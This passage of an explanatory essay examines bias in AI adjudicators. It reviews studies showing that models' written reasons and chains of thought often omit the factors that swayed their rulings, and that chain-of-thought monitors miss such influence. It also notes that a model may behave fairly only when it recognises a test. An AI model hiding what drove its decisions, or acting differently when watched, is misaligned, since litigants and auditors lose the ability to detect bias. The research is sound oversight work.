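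The results on language may matter even more to courts. Gemma 3 12B was more likely to reject a loan application if it contained grammatical mistakes, even when the finances were the same, and it cited the credit score as the reason. A tenant who writes a claim in a second language without a lawyer could lose for a similar reason without ever finding out.

### What counts as a bias, and as citing it

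Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that a factor causes, whether or not that factor should count. Religion clearly shouldn't affect a loan. A lender might argue that a carefully written application says something about the borrower, but a court could hardly argue the same about a tenant's grammar. Their 52 findings are therefore candidates for investigation, and each needs a legal judgment before anyone can call it discrimination.

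Models often cited the factors that the researchers tested. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, which behaved differently from the others, the researchers tested nearly 1,900 combinations of model and factor that they did not classify as unverbalized biases. In 47 percent of these, the model already cited the factor routinely before anyone varied it. In another 36 percent, it cited the factor often enough to exceed the threshold in cases where the decision flipped. In only 17 percent was the reason that the factor had no significant effect.

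Some of the largest effects were disclosed in the written reasons, which is evidence in favour of reading them. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptances by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location every time. But location and experience are respectable grounds for choosing an employee, and written reasons seem to reveal such factors more reliably than ones an employer would have to hide.

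A model can also cite a factor while denying that it mattered. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, and Grok mentioned it in 67.5 percent. In loan cases, Grok sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Dismissing a factor this way counts as citing it, so a model can pass the citation test even if the factor it dismissed influenced the decision. Such remarks are still useful because they show readers which factor to test.

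The method held up fairly well when the researchers checked it. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias secretly in 40 set-ups and openly in another 40. The method caught 34 of the secret biases and correctly set aside all of the open ones. The model that checks for citations matched human readers' judgments on 84 of 100 samples, and most of its errors were marking citations where people found none. Because of those errors, the study is more likely to have missed hidden biases than to have reported false ones.

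Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes its reasons more faithful. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built from the same base. On the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases, and each cited about 97 percent of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. By contrast, an earlier study by Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged planted hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other models. Reasoning models' better results on hints may therefore not carry over to details like religion or grammar, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

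### Models that grade texts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found much larger effects in a different setting. Their "judges" are language models that grade writing, a common way to evaluate other AI systems, rather than decide legal disputes. Each of six models read two answers to a factual question, or two short stories, chose the better one and gave a brief reason.

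The researchers attached invented labels to the texts. For example, they told the model that an educated person had written the first story and an uneducated person the second, and then swapped the labels. The shift is the difference in how often the model chose the first text under the two arrangements. These are some of the results:

| Label favoured | Model | Texts | Shift, in percentage points | Reasons that mention the label |
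|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated author | Qwen3 235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Educated author | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 65 | 1.5% |
| Human author, not an AI | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | Qwen3 235B | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | GPT-4o | Answers | 30 | 0% |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were partial exceptions. On factual questions they often mentioned the date or the author's education, but the labels still shifted their choices. Both models mentioned the labels much less often when they graded stories. Averaged over all models and labels, the shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18), while the models mentioned the labels less often (2 percent against 10). If the same holds in law, written reasons will be less informative in cases that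 give the judge more discretion.

Some models' reasons also overstated the effect of ethnicity. Labels for the author's ethnicity had no consistent effect on any model's choices, yet on factual questions Qwen3 mentioned them in 46 percent of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 25 percent. Someone who read those reasons would suspect a racial bias that the test didn't find. Labels for gender had little effect, and no model mentioned them. But with only 100 pairs of texts in each condition, the test was probably too small to detect gaps of 3 or 4 points like those in the loan and hiring tests.

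Marioriyad and colleagues told the models to give their choice before their reason, the same order Arbitrus uses in its opinions. The reasons were also short, which left little room to cover everything that mattered. A model that reasons at length before deciding might do better. Several of the models were also already old when the study appeared. The study is good evidence against trusting a brief explanation written after a verdict, but weaker evidence about a long chain of thought.

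### The argument from necessary reasoning

Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the useful question is whether the chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that models use for tasks needing memory or planning. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a fairly reliable record of how they got the answer, because they needed the written steps to reach it.

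*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts the idea more precisely. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer flows along the path

P → C → A

When a model's reasoning is unfaithful, some of it goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the chain of thought, which may be a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway. The chain of thought is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

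A model's written reasoning often affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. An element that appeared in more than 99 percent of their normal answers appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often after the hints were inserted.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the well-known failures all came from tasks the models could do without reasoning, and that a reader can monitor the reasoning when a task requires it. Dhoot repeated their experiment with 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When using a hint required computation, they followed it without acknowledgment hardly more often than chance would explain.

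Another defence is that every explanation has to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a test that looks for mentions of a hint may count an incomplete explanation as one that misrepresents the decision. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fault, but it doesn't help much with bias. If a tenant loses because of their surname, an explanation that omits the surname is no more useful to them than a false one.

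Difficulty alone doesn't seem to make reasoning more faithful. Anthropic reports that models in the 2025 hint study acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. This can be consistent with Emmons and colleagues' argument, because a model needs no reasoning to use a hint that gives the answer, however hard the question is. A model might even rely on the hint more when it can't solve the problem itself.

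### Necessary reasoning that still leaves out a factor

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) challenge the argument most directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models hard prediction tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details and laboratory results. They looked only at cases where a model would have given the correct diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time without a chain of thought. In those cases, the reasoning can't have been a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

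They removed one detail from the file, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the diagnosis. If p₁ is the probability with the detail and p₀ the probability without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the diagnoses that must have depended on the detail. Suppose a tenant loses 60 percent of the time when the file gives her surname and 48 percent of the time when it doesn't. R is then 0.12/0.60, or 0.2, so at least a fifth of her losses depended on the surname, and faithful reasons should cite it at least that often. Comparing the citation rate with R avoids the problem with a fixed 30 percent threshold.

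For the model Qwen3-8B, R was at least 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for a note about thyroid medication. The reasoning almost never gave either as a factor. A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so there was no need to hide its influence.

In a further experiment, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and inserted the sex only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7 percent of the usual effect, which suggests that the patient's sex influenced the answer mostly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't present it as a factor. Something similar may have happened in the loan cases, where the applicant's religion or ethnicity changed how the model described the same debt or income.

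These results come from fairly small models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues also expect reasoning to be more revealing when a model needs many consecutive steps to use the factor.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found some support for that idea in seven larger reasoning models. In one task, a model chose between two options, such as two airlines, after the user mentioned in passing that one had treated its workers badly. A checker built on GPT-5 was given the exact remark to look for and read the model's reasoning. It found signs of the remark's influence in only 12 percent of the cases where the remark had changed the model's choice.

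The researchers then split the fact into linked statements scattered through the prompt: one company runs the airline, another handles its baggage, and the baggage company withheld overtime pay. The models now had to infer the fact before it could affect them, and the checker detected the influence much more often, but still only 51 percent of the time.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that irrelevant remarks could shift numerical ratings, such as a patient's comment during medical triage that Mercury was in retrograde. A court that asks a model to rate a witness's credibility from 1 to 10 should expect similar problems.

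### A close ruling on a short file

Suppose the deposit case depends on whether a stain was there before the tenant moved in, and the file contains only a lease and two short statements that contradict each other. A model can give a verdict on this file without first writing out its reasoning. Writing it out may improve the verdict, but the model doesn't need to do so as it would for a long multiplication.

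A close case also fails the test that Bürger and colleagues use for necessary reasoning. To pass, the model must give its eventual verdict less than 1 percent of the time when it answers without reasoning. If the only possible verdicts are "allowed" and "dismissed", it might give each about half the time, so neither would count as depending on the chain of thought. The researchers chose tasks with many possible answers, including one with 48 diseases, so that a model couldn't easily reach the right one by luck.

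The model may also reach its verdict early. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after their answer is fixed. In the deposit case, most of the opinion might then be an argument for a result that was already certain.

Even if the model had to reason about the stain, it could react to the surname without reasoning, because reacting to a name, a religion or a grammatical mistake doesn't require connecting several scattered facts. And in a close case, such as the war crimes appeal, the law can support a sound opinion for either side.

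A model's written reasons are probably more informative in longer cases. In a construction dispute, the model might have to work out which deadline applied, whether the contractor gave notice in time and how much the delay cost. A lawyer could use its reasoning about those steps to find a mistake in the dates. But if the notice depended on a phone call that the two sides remember differently, the model could still accept one witness's account over the other's because of a surname, and its calculation of the deadline wouldn't reveal that.

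## Whether outsiders can audit an adjudicator

Reading a model's opinions is a poor way to find out whether a factor like a surname affected a ruling, because such factors rarely appear in them. Running the model is much better. How much an outside auditor can learn depends on their access. Some can only submit cases and read the rulings, while others also get the training data and records of past decisions. Very few can examine the model's activations.

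### How many cases a test needs

An auditor only needs to be able to submit cases to run a counterfactual test. Suppose she wants to know whether a foreign-looking surname lowers tenants' win rate in deposit cases by 3 percentage points. She submits each file twice, once with a local surname and once with a foreign-looking one. A pair scores +1 if the tenant wins only under the local surname, −1 if the tenant wins only under the foreign-looking one, and 0 if the result is the same. The average score estimates the difference in win rates.

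If a share f of the pairs flip, the standard error of the average over n pairs is about √(f/n). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap d at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × f / d²

If 20 percent of pairs flip, a 3-point gap requires about 1,740 pairs, or nearly 3,500 runs. The power calculations in *Biases in the Blind Spot* agree, with 1,600 pairs enough to detect a gap of 3.1 points. Smaller gaps quickly become expensive:

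| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 10% flip | Pairs needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Running the same files twice saves the auditor a lot of work. If she instead compared two separate sets, and tenants won about half the time, she would need nearly 4,400 files in each set to detect a 3-point gap.

Testing many factors also raises the cost. With 50 factors, correcting for false alarms raises the requirement to about 3,800 pairs per factor, or 380,000 runs in total. A developer could afford that, but a tenants' charity might not be able to. The search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* cut its costs by about a third by ending the test of a factor early when its effect was already clear or unlikely to become significant.

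### What a pass covers

If the auditor runs 1,740 pairs and finds no difference, the margin of error is still about 2 percentage points in either direction. If the court decides 2,000 claims a year from tenants with foreign-looking surnames, a 2-point gap would mean that 40 of them lose their deposits. A pass therefore means that any gap is probably small. A pass from only 200 pairs means very little, because a test of that size would often miss an 8-point gap.

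The pass also covers only the factor that the auditor varied. An automated search can test more factors, but only those that a person or a model has proposed. Its results can also differ between runs. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time but a bias towards proficient English only four times. It is also hard to write pairs of files that differ in only one factor. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors because adding or removing them would have changed something else in the file.

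An audit's result also depends on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and anti-bias instruction. An auditor therefore needs the court's actual prompt and files as messy as real ones. Karvonen and Marks also point out that a model may behave fairly only because it recognises a test. Realistic files may help with this problem too.

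Finally, a passed audit applies to only one version of the model. The cryptocurrency disputes showed that an update can shift rulings towards one side, so a court would have to repeat the audit after every update. This would be tedious, but it would mostly take computer time.

### Training data and decision logs

A decision log records each file, the prompt, the model version and the resulting ruling. With a good log, an auditor can draw test cases from real disputes and confirm that the version she tested is the one the court uses. She can also compare how often different groups win. A difference in win rates doesn't establish bias, but she can use it to decide where to run counterfactual tests.

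This comparison is harder because logs rarely record a litigant's ethnicity or religion. European data protection law restricts collecting such information. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. It now extends to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems, but only where processing this information is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

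Training data can show where a bias might come from. An auditor with the American Arbitration Association's past construction awards could check, before running the model, whether they favoured main contractors. She couldn't tell from the awards whether the model had learned any such bias, so she would have to test the model separately.

The training data also shows which cases the model has already seen. A model that has memorised a judgment can repeat the result, so testing it on that case doesn't show whether it can work the result out. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, noticed such memorisation in early experiments on European Court of Human Rights cases, especially famous ones. They therefore used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but about half of these could still have been in the training data of the model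 they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and they couldn't check without access to that data.

A court's own log may lack the text most useful to an auditor. OpenAI charges for GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning but doesn't release it, so a court couldn't keep the model's chain of thought for a later audit. This reasoning averaged between 1,700 and 3,550 tokens per case, depending on the prompt, and was longer than the model's written assessment. OpenAI may return a short summary, but under the simplest prompt the summary was empty half the time.

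### Editing the activations

An auditor who can read and change the activations can look for the information about race or sex that the model computes, then see how the decision changes without it. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing to do this. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on many short invented scenarios in which the person appears to be either black or white. At each layer, or stage of the network's computation, average the activations for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
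2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real file, move every activation v to that midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group's activations average 3 along the direction u and the other group's average −1, the midpoint is 1. Activations at 2.6 and −0.4 would both move to 1. The edit changes only the component along u, so most of what the model has computed about the file stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex and applied both edits at every layer and every token.

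They tested the edit on four open models that favoured black and female candidates when the prompt included realistic details. After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions it used came from invented scenarios.

The edit also worked when résumés contained only a proxy for race. In another test, anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests that a model turns different clues about race into much the same internal signal. If so, editing the signal could reduce bias that remains after names are deleted.

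The cost varied between models. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of candidates it chose to interview under the realistic prompt:

| Model | Exam score before and after | Interview rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
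| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain the full 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the less favoured half of the candidates adds only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap adds another 6, for a total of 12. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. Landlords in a deposit court would have good reason to object if a correction for racial bias also led the model to allow many more claims.

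The experiment covered only hiring, two racial groups and two sexes. Extending the edit to religion or disability would require examples that isolate each. Courts also hear cases about race, and a model that can't distinguish black from white litigants may be unable to decide a discrimination claim properly.

The researchers also explored whether a model's activations could reveal a bias before it appeared in decisions. When features related to race or gender had more influence on a model's yes-or-no answer, the model seemed to show larger gaps later, under realistic prompts. But the researchers had few models to compare, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

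### The internal causes of a biased grade

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, went further in tracing a bias to its cause. They added irrelevant cues to answers that seven models graded from 1 to 10. A note that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's grades by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92 percent had found it helpful also lowered them slightly. GPT-4.1 was the least sensitive of the seven to negative cues, but they still affected its grades.

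The researchers examined the activations of three smaller open models. For each cue, they compared the activations with and without it in cases where the grade had changed substantially, and found a direction v that summarised the difference. They then changed the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

When Xu and colleagues added the direction to an answer with no cue, the grade fell as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue returned the grade to nearly its original level. Adding a random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction is therefore enough to produce the bias and to reverse it, though the researchers don't claim that it is the only way a cue can affect a grade.

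An auditor could use such directions to flag individual decisions. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on them to identify which grades a cue had lowered, then tested it on three sets of questions left out of its training. Given one lowered grade and one fair one, it ranked them correctly about 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a language model that read only the text and 50 percent for guessing. A more complicated predictor did better on familiar questions but worse on new ones.

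This would be useful for choosing which rulings a person should check first, but it is too unreliable to clear a ruling of bias. The directions were also partly specific to each cue. When the researchers used one cue's direction to imitate another, the effect was less than half as large, so an auditor who finds the direction for reviewers' opinions still has to find the one for a surname. All of this requires access to a model's internals, which anyone can examine in an open model, but for GPT, Claude or Gemini an auditor needs the developer's cooperation.

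### Models as graders of legal reasoning

Some auditors may want to know whether an adjudicator's legal reasoning is sound. Thousands of opinions would take lawyers a long time to read, so other models could grade them instead. Raina and colleagues tested this with cases about freedom of expression. GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case and assessed in writing whether the state had violated the right. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, graded how thoroughly it handled each step of the legal test compared with the court's own judgment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same grading.

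The models agreed with one another moderately well, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their correlations with the students' average grades were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but can't replace human graders.

The students, however, scored only 0.09 for agreement with one another on the same chance-corrected scale. Their grades were usually within one point of each other, but nearly all were 4s and 5s, which left little variation to agree about. The average of three such graders is a noisy standard, and by a rough calculation, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with it. The models' low correlations are therefore partly due to noise in the students' grades, and the study can't show how well models would match experienced human rights lawyers.

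The models were more useful for simpler questions. They agreed with the students at least 96 percent of the time on whether a step of the legal test was present, and both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order. An auditor could reasonably have a model check whether an opinion addresses the burden of proof. Having it judge how well the opinion does so is much riskier, especially since several models may agree only because they share the same preferences.

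Good grades also didn't mean correct predictions. GPT-5.4 predicted the court's ruling in 77 to 82 percent of the 22 cases that the students graded, depending on the prompt, but always answering "violation" would have been right in 77 percent. Its assessments averaged 4.27 for thoroughness when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

One of these cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted the restriction, partly because prison staff can't realistically check large piles of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. With the most detailed prompt, it also leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful without firmly deciding, apparently influenced by a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. The comparison was a little unfair because the model hadn't seen the parties' submissions,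 which showed the court that nobody disputed the legal basis. But an auditor who checked only whether each step was present would have missed these weaknesses.

### Rules that anyone can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts and other institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough for a person to read in full, rather than audit black boxes. An explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful to it, because if it were, the explanation could replace the model.

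Rudin's best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

A defendant can check a rule that uses his age, sex and number of prior offences in a minute. If the file lists four prior offences and he has only two, he can see that the mistake matters. He can also argue that the rule shouldn't count his age and sex. With COMPAS, he would know his answers to the questionnaire and his score, but not how one led to the other.

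A readable rule can still be unfair. Its error rates may be unequal, and the number of prior offences still depends partly on where the police patrol. But people who disagree about the rule can see what it says, and they can check whether it uses surnames by reading it instead of doing thousands of paired runs.

Rudin's approach suits risk scores because they use a few facts that a clerk can record and predict an outcome that someone can later check. Contested legal argument has neither feature. In the deposit case, a short rule could make the landlord lose for missing the deadline to return the money, but no short rule can determine whether a carpet stain is fair wear and tear or which of two witnesses is telling the truth.

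A developer could have a person or a language model turn such questions into numbers, such as 7 out of 10 for the landlord's credibility, and feed those into a readable formula. The formula would be transparent, but the surname could still influence that score. It would be sensible to use readable rules for deadlines, interest and arithmetic, and to test whatever decides the rest.

### Trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

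The person whose case the system decides usually has less access than any of these auditors. The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin ruling that allowed COMPAS to take sex into account. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

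Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and wouldn't reveal how it weighed his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and scores in his own report and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

The court did bar judges from using the COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain the score to carry written warnings for the judge, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk more often than it should. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

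These warnings don't help a defendant much. A judge who is told that nobody outside the company knows how the score works still doesn't know how far to discount it. The court could have protected the formula and still let Loomis's lawyers enter altered answers to see how the score changed. ProPublica's audit that year showed that outsiders can measure error rates without the formula, but it required thousands of scores and arrest records, and it couldn't explain any one defendant's score.

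### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law gives individuals more. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found their credit inadequate. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, resisted giving more details, citing trade secrecy.

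The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't exclude the customer's right whenever a trade secret is involved.

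The court in effect suggested a counterfactual test of one person's case. A tenant whose case was decided by an AI adjudicator might learn, for example, that she would have won with a signed inventory. This is more useful than a list of weights, and a company can produce it without revealing its model. But the company would normally choose which changes to report, and it can't report the effect of changing the tenant's surname if it has never tested that. If the adjudicator is a language model, the company would also have to run each version of the case many times, because the output can vary between runs.

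The right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, so it fits a model that decides cases better than one that drafts decisions for a judge. A draft might still count as an automated decision if the judge relies on it heavily. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

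### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the first broad law to set duties specifically for AI adjudicators. An annex lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Most drafting models would therefore count as high-risk, but a tool that only transcribes hearings would not. According to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the 2026 amendments did not change the substance of this list.

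The provider of a high-risk system must examine the training data for likely biases, document how the system works, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties would create much of the evidence an auditor needs.

They don't apply yet. The European Union postponed the start date for the uses in this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by October 2026.

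Even then, most of the evidence will go to public authorities. The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand the documentation, training data and, in some cases, source code. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can get documents through those authorities when they need them for their work. An equality body could therefore ask to see how a provider checked its adjudicator for bias, but a tenant who suspects she lost her case because of her surname has no such right.

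She does have a right to an explanation. Article 86 requires the organisation that used the system to give people a clear account of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, this right also covers decisions in which a human is involved, so it would apply when a judge signs a model's draft. It does not let her run the case again under another name.

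The start date of this right is slightly unclear. The text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties, but not Article 86, which still applies from 2 August 2026. A person could therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems before the rules that classify a system as high-risk take effect in December 2027.

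Older systems intended for public authorities, which would include courts, have until 2 August 2030 to meet the new duties. A private system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If replacing the underlying language model doesn't count as such a change, an arbitration company that launches its product in November 2027 could keep updating the model for years without having to comply.

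## Whether human review removes the bias that remains

Nearly every court and arbitration service that uses a language model has a person approve the result. Brazil's judges must review generated text, the AAA's human arbitrators revise and sign the AI's drafts, and the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Human review protects litigants from bias only if the reviewer can recognise a biased draft and is willing to change it.

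### What the reviewer would have to notice

Suppose a judge receives the deposit file with a draft that dismisses the tenant's claim. The draft covers the inventory, the carpet and the burden of proof, and it cites the right statute. The model would have drafted a decision allowing the claim if the same file had a local surname on it, but the judge sees only the dismissal. That draft doesn't mention the surname, and its reasons are ones a good judge might have given.

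The reviewing judge could catch many other mistakes, such as a wrong date, an invented precedent or a missing argument, by checking the draft against the file. But a surname mostly changes the result in close cases, where the law can reasonably support either outcome. If she changes a draft only when she thinks it is legally wrong, she would sign the dismissal, and she would also have signed a draft that decided the other way.

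Even a judge who rethinks some cases from scratch removes less bias than one might expect. Suppose the model's drafts give tenants with local surnames a win rate g points higher than tenants with foreign-looking surnames and equally good claims. The judge decides a share s of the cases afresh, choosing them without regard to surname, and signs the draft in the rest. If her own decisions have a gap of h points, the gap in the final rulings is

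(1 − s)g + sh

If g is 5 points and she decides a fifth of the cases from scratch with no bias, the gap falls only to 4 points. To cut it to 1 point, she would have to decide 80 percent of the cases from scratch, which would use up most of the time that the drafts save. If her own decisions have a gap of 10 points in the same direction, deciding a fifth of the cases herself raises the final gap to 6 points.

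Keeping a tally wouldn't help her much either. Suppose she signs 2,000 rulings in a year, 400 of them involving tenants with foreign-looking surnames. If bias lowered those tenants' win rate by 3 percentage points, 12 more of them would lose. But if tenants win about half the time, the standard error of the difference in win rates between the two groups is about 2.8 points, so she couldn't distinguish the bias from chance.

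### Anchoring and automation bias

A draft can also change what the judge thinks, because people's judgments tend to move towards the first number or answer they see, an effect called anchoring. If a judge would have chosen 36 months without the draft, but the draft proposes 40 and she moves halfway towards it, the sentence will be 38. Her review has then halved the model's error, but she may believe she reached the figure independently.

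Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in judges and jurors, including one by Englich and colleagues (2006) on how irrelevant numbers influence legal experts' sentences. They also cite a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of real court cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. The results were consistent with anchoring. The judges in those cases were in a similar position to a judge with a faulty draft, since the recommended sentence was wrong but carried official authority.

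Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and neglect other information. Research in other fields suggests that it depends partly on workload and on how a person thinks. Workload is a serious concern in courts that adopt AI to cope with too many cases. A Brazilian judge who closes 2,000 cases a year and works 1,800 hours has an average of 54 minutes for each case, including hearings.

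In a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni, judges said they weighed many factors when they set bail, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Judges who review a model's draft decision could easily come to rely on it in the same way.

### What judges do with algorithmic advice

The best field evidence concerns criminal risk scores and shows little automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds that judges often override the scores and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

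The first randomised field trial, by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, covered 1,891 cases. In some cases but not others, judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score that adds up nine factors. When they received it, they followed it 70 percent of the time. But the recommendation made no significant difference to how often they released people who went on to reoffend or were too strict with people who didn't. This held for both sexes and across races.

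The 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often the advice changed a decision, because it includes cases where the judge would have made the same choice anyway. The trial could also have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and about 30 percent of defendants had a bad outcome, the standard error of the difference was about 2.1 percentage points, so a change of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone undetected. The margin of error was wider for any one racial group.

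The advice may not have been very good. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than judges deciding alone, mainly by calling for cash bail from people who didn't need it. Where that is true, judges are right to override the score, and a null result is better than the result of always following it.

Overrides can also introduce bias. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its sentencing judges a risk score to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined which offenders judges sentenced differently from the score's recommendation. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while black offenders received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another racial group may explain the difference. The score's influence also declined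 over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were learning to defer to it.

Stevenson and Doleac estimate that consistently following the score would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. Their estimate assumes that prisoners would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, an assumption that also weakened the New York bail study. Still, the Virginia evidence shows that a human reviewer can reduce a machine's bias in some cases while adding the reviewer's own in others, so h in the formula above isn't zero.

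Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave before trial. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that extra information helps only judges who can tell which of it is relevant.

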